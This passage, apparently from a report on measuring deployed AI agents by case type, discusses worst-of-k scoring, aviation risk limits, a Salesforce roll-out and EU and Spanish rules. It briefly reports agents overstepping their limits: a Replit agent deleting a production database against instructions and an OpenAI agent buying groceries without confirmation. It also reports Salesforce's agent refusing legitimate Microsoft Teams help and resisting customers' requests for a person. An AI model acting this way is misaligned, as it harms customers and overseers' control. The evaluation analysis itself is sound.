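Health benchmarks often use a different worst-case measure, called worst-of-k or worst-at-k. The evaluator asks a model the same question several times, scores each answer, and keeps the lowest of k scores. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) gives the formula as

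worst-of-k = average over all cases of the lowest score among k answers

and applies it to 74 dental cases with ten answers each. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is the same as pass^k, the share of cases an agent solves in all k attempts.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, made the measure well known. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

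*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs*, the journal version of the clinical benchmark with weights from 1 to 5, reported drops of a similar size or larger. Each model answered 60 cases ten times. At k = 10, the medical model MedGPT lost about a third of its score, and Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which makes MedGPT. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

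Some of the drop is inevitable, because the lowest of ten scores can never be higher than their average. Grading errors add to the drop for the same reason that small samples exaggerate the worst group. Still, repeated answers can reveal a real danger. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave dangerous advice in 12 responses (7.4%), each from a different case. So in 22% of the cases, at least one of three patients with the same problem would have received dangerous advice.

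Worst-of-k adds nothing when an agent always fails the same cases, because the worst-of-k score then equals the average score at every k. *CARM* (2026) also warns against treating worst-of-k as a test of how a model handles changed or hostile inputs, because the questions stay the same and only the answers vary.

Newer models may have fewer such lapses. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other doctors and found fewer failures, such as missed warning signs. OpenAI also says that the share of real health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The text gives no worst-of-k score. The 71% figure counts responses with trivial and dangerous errors the same, so the share could have fallen this much without any change in the most serious mistakes.

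### Fixed limits in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each level of severity. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these approximate maximums for each way an aircraft's systems can fail.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
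| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each failure in an aircraft has to meet its own probability limit, so a manufacturer can't offset unreliable flight controls with very reliable cabin lighting. No single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The FAA describes the probability limits as guidelines and says that meeting them is not necessarily enough to win approval.

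These limits imply severity weights. Each of the last two steps in the table makes the limit 100 times stricter. If each level were meant to allow the same expected harm, a catastrophic failure would count 10,000 times as much as a major one. The ratios of 4 and 5 in the Princeton and medical scales are far smaller.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure of one in a billion comes from an overall target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

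A service company could divide its own allowance in the same way. Suppose it accepts one serious failure in 10,000 cases, and serious failures could happen in 20 types of case. An equal split allows each type one serious failure per 200,000 cases of all types. If identity theft makes up 1% of all cases, the agent may seriously mishandle at most one identity theft case in 2,000. By the rule of three, verifying this takes about 6,000 identity theft cases without a serious failure, which would take six months at a company that handles 100,000 cases a month.

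Stricter limits quickly become impractical to test. A limit of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 cases without a failure. Kim, Gu and Tiwari (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that a small subset of inputs caused most failures on variations of school maths problems. Concentrating tests on those inputs required up to 156 times fewer answers than random testing. The reduction would probably be smaller in customer service, where problems don't come from adjustable templates.

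Aircraft makers can't fly a billion test hours, so they calculate the probability of a catastrophe partly from the failure rates of separate backup systems. If two systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. A company can't assume that two language models checking each other will fail independently, because models from rival companies often make the same mistake.

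Some industrial limits count failures per demand, meaning each time the equipment has to act, which is equivalent to failures per encounter for self-driving cars. Rabanser and colleagues cite a limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 for SIL 4, the strictest class of safety equipment. Engineers usually describe that class as a range, from one in 100,000 demands to one in 10,000. The comparable figure for an agent is its failure rate among identity theft cases.

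### When a limit does harm

Limits make the most sense for harm that nobody can undo or compensate for. Rabanser and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025 that illustrate the difference. An OpenAI agent bought groceries for $31.43 without getting the required confirmation, which a refund could fix. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions not to make such changes. If the customer could not recover the data, even a thousand successful edits would not make up for the loss.

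But a strict limit can block an improvement. Suppose a company allows its agent to fail on no more than 10% of identity theft cases. The agent fails on 11%, while the staff who would otherwise handle those cases fail on 15%. Enforcing the limit would leave four more victims in every hundred without help. A limit should therefore account for what would happen without the agent. The company could require the agent to do at least as well as staff, and apply an absolute limit only where it would rather offer no service than a bad one.

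British safety practice softens limits in another way, by sorting risks into three bands, according to the risk consultancy Risktec. Above an upper threshold, a risk is intolerable whatever the benefits. Below a lower threshold, it is broadly acceptable and needs only monitoring. Between the two, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost outweighs the improvement. Near the top of this middle band, the operator has to continue until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A company could treat failure rates above 20% on identity theft as intolerable and rates below 1% as acceptable, then use expected harm to decide how much to spend on anything in between.

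### Facts that should decide the choice

The weight of a rare failure should depend first on whether the company can reverse it before it does lasting damage. If the agent cancels the wrong order and an employee can restore it the same day, a rare failure may be barely worse than a routine one. The ratio could then fall below 2.8, and A would be the better agent even by expected harm. Researchers at Princeton University consider undo mechanisms especially important where no person checks the agent's actions before they take effect. For irreversible actions, such as deleting an account's records, a limit is safer than a weighted average.

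A company can also remove the possibility of such a failure. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts avoiding a hazard ahead of controlling it. It says the regulator would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because the design could lead to a runaway reaction. Similarly, a company can choose not to give an agent a tool for deleting records, which works even if nobody can estimate how often the agent would misuse it.

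Weighting rare cases by frequency or expected harm is easiest to justify when any customer could have the next rare case and the same customers benefit from better routine service. The worst-group score deserves more weight when the same people repeatedly experience the failures, particularly if they can't switch to another service. It is even harder to justify harm to people who aren't customers by pointing to an average benefit for customers, which was part of the dispute over pausing Waymo's cars near schools.

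If staff can take over the rare cases, the company may not have to choose between the agents' strengths. If staff handle the identity theft cases and fail on 5% of them, while A handles the routine cases, the overall failure rate is 4.0% and the expected harm is 6.5 per 100 cases, better than either agent alone. The worst-group score and the CVaR match B's. This works only if the company can recognise identity theft when a case arrives and staff have time for 1% of the work.

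Having a person approve each action also lowers the standard the agent must meet. Researchers at Princeton University say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. But the reviewer has to catch the errors, and an employee who approves hundreds of correct refunds a day may stop reading them closely and would then probably miss the rare bad one.

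When nobody can say how bad a failure would be, any severity weight is a guess. HSE advises precaution when there is good reason to think serious harm might occur but the evidence is too uncertain to assess the risk. It suggests basing controls on credible scenarios, from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, but it accepts that a thorough and persistent search that finds nothing may be informative. A company that has reviewed five identity theft cases without finding a failure has not made such a search. Until it has, it could base the weight on a plausible bad outcome, such as a victim losing her savings, and lower it if it finds from its records that most victims get their money back.

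## Reporting by case type and acting on the results

Once a company has listed its case types, sampled them and chosen severity weights, it can put the results on one page. The table shows one month's results for a hypothetical agent at a company that receives 100,000 cases a month.

| Case type | Share of cases | Agent's cases reviewed | Agent's failure rate (95% interval) | Staff failure rate (95% interval) | Severity weight | Escalated | Repeat contacts |
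|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and payment status | 60% | 200 | 2% (1–5%) | 3% (1–8%) | 1 | 2% | 8% |
| Refunds and returns | 25% | 200 | 5% (3–9%) | 5% (2–11%) | 2 | 6% | 15% |
| Cancellations | 10% | 200 | 4% (2–8%) | 6% (3–12%) | 2 | 8% | 10% |
| Disputed charges | 4.5% | 200 | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (6–17%) | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| Identity theft | 0.5% | 200 | 40% (33–47%) | 10% (6–17%) | 50 | 12% | 9% |

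Two totals go beneath the table, each with its weights stated:

failure rate, weighted by share of cases: agent 3.7%, staff 4.2%

expected harm per 100 cases, weighted by share and severity: agent 21.3, staff 12.5

**Case type and share.** A fixed procedure labels each case from the customer's first message, before anyone decides who will handle it. Each type's share is its fraction of all the cases that arrive. A real page also needs a row for cases that fit no type, because growth in that row may be the first sign of a new problem.

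**Number reviewed.** Reviewers read the same number of cases of each type, so the rarest type gets as much attention as the commonest.

The failure rate is the share of cases in which the company's records show, 30 days later, that the customer's problem was unsolved or wrongly solved. Cases that the agent hands over still count as the agent's cases.

**Staff comparison.** The company sends a small random sample of each case type to staff, and reviewers read 100 of those cases per type. The staff total gives each type the same weight as the agent's total does, so the case mix can't explain a difference between the two.

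The severity weights are the company's own judgement, and readers who disagree can recalculate the total. Even if a mishandled dispute were no worse than a mishandled status question, the agent would still do more harm than staff if an identity theft failure were more than about five times as bad as either.

The escalation and repeat-contact columns help explain the failures but aren't counted in either total. The agent fails on 40% of identity theft cases but escalates only 12%, so it often doesn't recognise that it needs help. Few of these customers come back within seven days, probably because they believe what the agent told them.

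The two failure rates are too close to tell apart. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in the agent's favour to 2 points against it. The difference in harm is much clearer. If the weights are right, the agent causes between 3 and 14 more units of harm per 100 cases. Identity theft makes up 0.5% of the cases but accounts for nearly half of the agent's harm.

### When only the case mix changes

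Suppose a sale the next month brings more returns and disputes. Status questions fall from 60% to 50% of cases, refunds rise from 25% to 32%, and disputes rise from 4.5% to 7.5%. The agent's failure rate for each type stays the same, but its overall failure rate rises from 3.7% to 4.3%, which means about 600 more failures per 100,000 cases.

A company can separate the effect of the mix from a change in the agent by adding up two quantities over all the case types:

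effect of the mix = (new share − old share) × old failure rate

effect of the agent = new share × (new failure rate − old failure rate)

Here the first sum is (−0.10 × 2) + (0.07 × 5) + (0.03 × 15) = 0.6 points, and the second is zero. If engineers had also cut the failure rate on disputes from 15% to 12% that month, the second sum would have been −0.2 points. The total would still have risen, to 4.1%, and a manager who saw only that figure might have undone a fix that worked.

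Direct standardisation prevents this mistake. With the first month's mix as the fixed reference, the total would have fallen from 3.7% to 3.6%.

### Limits before release

Before releasing an agent, a company can set a maximum failure rate for each case type and compare it with the whole interval for that type. Suppose the limit is 10% for the three common types, 15% for identity theft, and 20% for disputes, where staff can reverse a wrong decision. The intervals for the common types are entirely below their limit, so the agent can start on those. The interval for identity theft is entirely above its limit, so people keep handling those cases. The interval for disputes, 11% to 21%, includes the limit. Another 200 reviews with the same failure rate would narrow it to between 12% and 19%, which is below the limit, and the company could then release the agent on disputes too.

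Pandey proposes a similar mechanism, in which a score below a threshold can block a release, trigger an alert or send a request to a person. A threshold on the overall score would not be enough. In one system he describes, software sometimes confused two clients with nearly identical records, and every later step passed its own checks on the wrong client's data. Overall accuracy hardly changed because only the ambiguous matches failed, and the fault took several days to find.

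### Staged roll-out at Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells business software, put its own agent, Agentforce, on its customer help site in October 2024. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* (2025) describes a planned four-week roll-out that began with 10% of logged-in users. According to VentureBeat, the agent had 126 conversations in the first week. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, read them all with his team.

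Reading conversations closely can reveal faults that nobody had thought to measure. For example, when customers mentioned a product called "live chat", the agent treated this as a request to speak to a person. But 126 conversations are too few to test rare case types.

A few weeks after the launch, the chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative and should learn from wider use. He had a point, because only a large volume of real cases will include many rare ones. But wider use also means that more customers meet a failure before anyone notices it. A company can get most of the benefit at less risk by expanding one case type at a time, as soon as enough cases of that type have passed their limit, while people continue to handle the dangerous ones.

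### Did Salesforce raise its handoff rate?

Salesforce says it chose to escalate more cases. Slowey told VentureBeat that his team had celebrated when the agent handed only 1% of conversations to a person. Then they read the transcripts and found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent "kept trying". Salesforce made it easier to reach someone, and the rate rose to about 5%. In Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), Slowey gave the rate as 4%, called it "purposeful" and said the company did not aim to lower it.

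He gave a trade site a different history. *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations* quotes him as saying that the rate was 26% at launch and that the company had "driven it down to just 5 percent". Both accounts could be true if the rate fell from 26% to 1% and then rose again. The confusion over "live chat" would help explain a high starting point. But neither article describes that whole sequence, and they suggest opposite lessons about whether a company should try to raise or lower the rate. The deliberate increase is plausible, but the evidence for it is an executive's recollection, without monthly figures.

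The story does illustrate a weakness in a common definition of resolution. In its list of support metrics, Salesforce counts an interaction as resolved if it ends without a handoff, and as abandoned if the customer leaves before asking anything. A customer who asked a question, failed to reach a person and gave up would therefore count as resolved. Salesforce also tracks resolutions that customers confirm, which avoids this problem when they respond.

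Joe Inzerillo, the company's chief digital officer, told VentureBeat that the agent handed off 5% of conversations and that the vast majority of the other 95% were resolved. The same article gives the resolution rate as 84%, which leaves about 11% of conversations neither resolved nor handed off. Inzerillo also said that satisfaction rose and that the agent and people together did better than either alone, but he gave no scores.

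Salesforce later reported that, after 2.6 million conversations, the agent resolved 63% of questions and customers were about as satisfied with it as with people. The fall from 84% could mean that customers were asking harder questions, that the company had tightened its definition of "resolved", or that the agent had got worse. Failure rates by case type would help show which explanation is right.

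Salesforce has published one breakdown, by language. VentureBeat reported a resolution rate of 87% in Japanese after three weeks, and Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started* gives 77% after more than 50,000 conversations. Early users may have asked easier questions, so the first weeks of a roll-out may not predict the rest.

### Sending a failing type to people

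Salesforce also routes by case type, and sends every customer who asks about renewing a contract to a person. The invented company could do the same with identity theft, which would mean moving one case in 200. If staff handled all of the identity theft cases at their usual failure rate, expected harm would fall by about a third, from 21.3 to 13.8 units per 100 cases.

The company would need staff for this work. At 40 minutes each, 500 identity theft cases a month would take about 330 hours, the working time of two people. But fraud victims write at all hours, and keeping one person available around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. Even then, that person would be busy with another victim nearly half the time when a new one wrote in. It is cheaper to train a larger group who also do other work and have them take fraud cases first.

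Disputes would be a worse use of staff time than identity theft cases. At 20 minutes each, staff would need 1,500 hours to handle 4,500 disputes and would prevent about 2,250 units of harm, or 1.5 an hour. On identity theft cases, they would prevent 7,500 units in 330 hours, or about 23 an hour. Staff might also do no better than the agent on disputes, since the intervals for the two overlap a good deal.

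Companies that cut too many staff may be unable to route cases back to people. CX Dive reported that Salesforce had reduced its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, although Salesforce says it moved hundreds of support engineers to other parts of the business. An employee who has not handled a fraud case for a year may need retraining before taking one again.

Routing cases to people works best when the cases first arrive, because on Taobao, ratings did not recover when people took over from the agent late in a chat with a frustrated customer. The company therefore also needs to measure how many identity theft cases its software recognises in the first message, because the agent still receives the cases the software misses.

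### Retesting after a fix

Once engineers have repaired the agent, the company should test it on new cases of the failing type, since the engineers may have used the old ones to make the repair. Staff can keep helping real fraud victims while the agent drafts each reply in the background and reviewers score the drafts. This protects customers, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a conversation after its own reply had changed the customer's response. A second stage, in which the agent talks to customers and an employee approves each action, tests more of this.

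With a 15% limit, the agent would pass a test of 100 new identity theft cases if it failed no more than seven. The company would receive 100 such cases in about six days. An agent with a true failure rate of 5% would pass nearly nine times in ten. An agent that matched the staff's 10% failure rate would pass only about one time in five, so the company might need a few hundred cases to test it fairly.

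The retest should cover the whole case type, because its failures may have more than one cause. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had fixed one cause. The retest should also include a sample of the other types, because a fix can cause new failures there. Early on, Salesforce's agent recommended a competitor's product, so the team gave it a list of competitors not to discuss. The agent then refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce, because Microsoft was on the list. The team replaced the list with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

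A new model's results also need to be reported by case type, even if it scores better on average. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that upgrades could break agents whose instructions and tests had been fitted to an older model. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones.

### What teams do now

The same study is the most detailed account of how companies evaluate their deployed agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 worked on systems in live use or in a pilot. Human review was the most common form of evaluation (74%), followed by language models used as judges (52%) and fixed rules (42%).

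The study's 74% figure is better read as the share of respondents who use human evaluation than as the share who "depend primarily" on it, the wording in the study's summary, because respondents could select several methods. Only 31 answered the question, so the 95% interval is roughly 57% to 86%. Respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and teams with something to hide may have declined to take part.

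Only 39% of the surveyed teams compared their agent with staff or existing software, and 26% said there was no meaningful baseline. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test cases with known answers and relied on methods such as user feedback and live experiments. In some fields, teams also learn the outcome late. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers, learns of errors only when a payment is lost or a patient's approval is delayed.

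The interviewed teams that used a language model as a judge all combined it with human review. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, experts checked the low-scoring answers, and reviewers read a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample was the only way to catch a wrong answer fluent enough to score high. If these teams also set a minimum number of reviews per case type, they would have most of what they need for a case-mix report.

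Pan and colleagues also found that teams limited the damage from failures they could not measure. Many released agents to their own employees first, let them read records but not change them, or required a person's approval at critical steps. About 68% of the surveyed agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. These sensible precautions reduce a team's need for precise failure rates, but that need grows when the company removes the person from the process.

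Newer industry research still emphasizes averages. The headline of Salesforce's *New Research* (May 2026) is that AI service agents are "delivering CSAT" (customer satisfaction). In Ada's survey, the businesses that measured AI and staff together couldn't give a separate figure for staff.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a breakdown by case type. The technical documentation for AI systems it classes as high-risk must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" as well as the overall expected accuracy, according to the European Commission's published text.

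That duty does not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duty applies from 2 August 2028, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

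An agent that decides who gets credit may fall within those fields, but one that answers questions about parcels and refunds normally will not. The wording also refers to groups of people rather than case types. A bank could show that its agent is equally accurate for older and younger customers without revealing that it fails both groups when they report identity theft.

Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies until 28 December 2026 to comply (KPMG, 2026). It lets companies use chatbots, but not as the only form of service, and customers must be able to ask for a person at any point. Companies must also answer 95% of calls, and 95% of requests for a person, "on average" in under three minutes.

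"On average" could mean that 95% of callers over the whole period must get an answer within three minutes, or that the average wait of the fastest 95% must be under three minutes. Suppose that out of 100 callers, 60 get through at once, 35 wait seven minutes and 5 wait an hour. The company fails on the first reading, because only 60% got through in time, but passes on the second, because the fastest 95 callers waited an average of 2.6 minutes. Neither reading limits how long the slowest 5% wait, and every identity theft call could be among them.

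Other parts of the Spanish law fit this subject better. It sets deadlines by type of problem:

| Type of problem | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Interruption of a continuous basic service, such as electricity | Reply within 2 hours |
| Billing errors and undue charges | Reply within 5 days |
| Everything else | Resolution within 15 working days |

Companies may not send a satisfaction survey before they have resolved the case, which would prevent some of the misleading scores of five that customers give in response to a polite promise. Replies must address every point the customer raised and may not be generic. If a request is incomplete, the company must give the customer at least ten working days to correct it before treating it as resolved, far longer than the 24 or 72 hours of silence that some vendors count as success. Each year, companies must measure their service against the law's standards,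 have an accredited auditor check that each measurement is within 5% of the true value, and publish the results online.

These rules mostly govern speed and access, so an agent could meet every deadline and still give wrong answers. They also don't cover many agents. The law applies to basic services such as energy, transport and post, and to other consumer businesses with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Financial companies follow their own rules and are exempt from the provisions on surveys, published evaluations and audits, even though banks handle some of the most damaging cases. Because it is a consumer law, it largely excludes agents that serve business customers, as Salesforce's does, or a company's own employees. Pan and colleagues found that such employees were the main users of 52% of the systems they surveyed.

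### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Reviewing cases by type takes a small share of a large service's staff time. The invented company reads 1,500 cases a month, including the staff's, at ten minutes each. That takes 250 hours, about 1.4% of the time staff would need to handle all 100,000 cases at 11 minutes each. The rest of the page comes mostly from data that companies already collect. Salesforce's help team follows 35 metrics on a scorecard that refreshes every two hours, according to Tableau, a Salesforce product. A company with 2,000 cases a month can't spare the staff time for the same review, and would receive only ten identity theft cases a month. It could review every case of its most dangerous types and pool the results over a year.

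Companies may also have good reasons not to publish the full page. Competitors could learn how much of each kind of work a company does, and criminals could learn that its agent is prone to errors in stolen-account cases. These risks are reasons to withhold particular rows, but not to skip compiling them. A company can let an outside auditor see everything and publish only whether each case type met its limit. Spain's law similarly gives auditors access to the people, places and records they need, while the public sees the evaluation.

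Small groups create a privacy problem. If a row shows that the agent failed all three customers in one town, a neighbour who knows one of them learns that it failed her. The usual remedy is to hide rows below a minimum size, such as ten cases, or to combine several months. If only one row is hidden and the page also gives the total, a reader who sees 40 failures in all and 37 in the other rows can work out the missing three, so the company has to hide a second row or round the figures. The internal version should still keep its smallest rows.

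### Redrawn case types

A company under pressure to meet limits for each case type could meet them by redefining the types. If the invented company merged identity theft with disputed charges, the combined failure rate would be 17.5%, below the 20% limit for disputes. With 200 reviews of each original type, the interval would be about 13% to 22%, which still includes the limit. But once further reviews brought the top of the interval below 20%, the agent would pass without solving a larger share of either type. Splitting a type can also hide a failure, because the resulting groups may be too small for any interval to lie clearly above the limit.

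Even a reasonable change of definition can produce a large apparent improvement. In July 2026 Intercom changed how it calculates the resolution rate of its agent, Fin. In an example on Intercom's help page, Fin was active in 750 conversations, had a chance to answer in 500 of them and resolved 250. The old rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%. The new rate leaves out conversations that the business's rules sent to staff before Fin could answer, so it is 250 out of 500, or 50%.

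Intercom has a fair argument that the new rate better describes how Fin performs when it gets to answer. It also explained the change, let customers switch between the two versions for about a month, and kept reporting the share of all conversations that Fin resolves, which is 25% under both versions. But sending its hardest topics to staff now raises a business's resolution rate, and anyone who compares June with August without knowing about the change will think the agent improved.

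A company can make such changes visible by setting its case types and limits before it sees the results, and by reporting results under both the old and new definitions for several months. It should also keep a row for each case type it has moved from the agent to staff, showing the staff's failure rate, because the move helps customers only if staff solve their problems.
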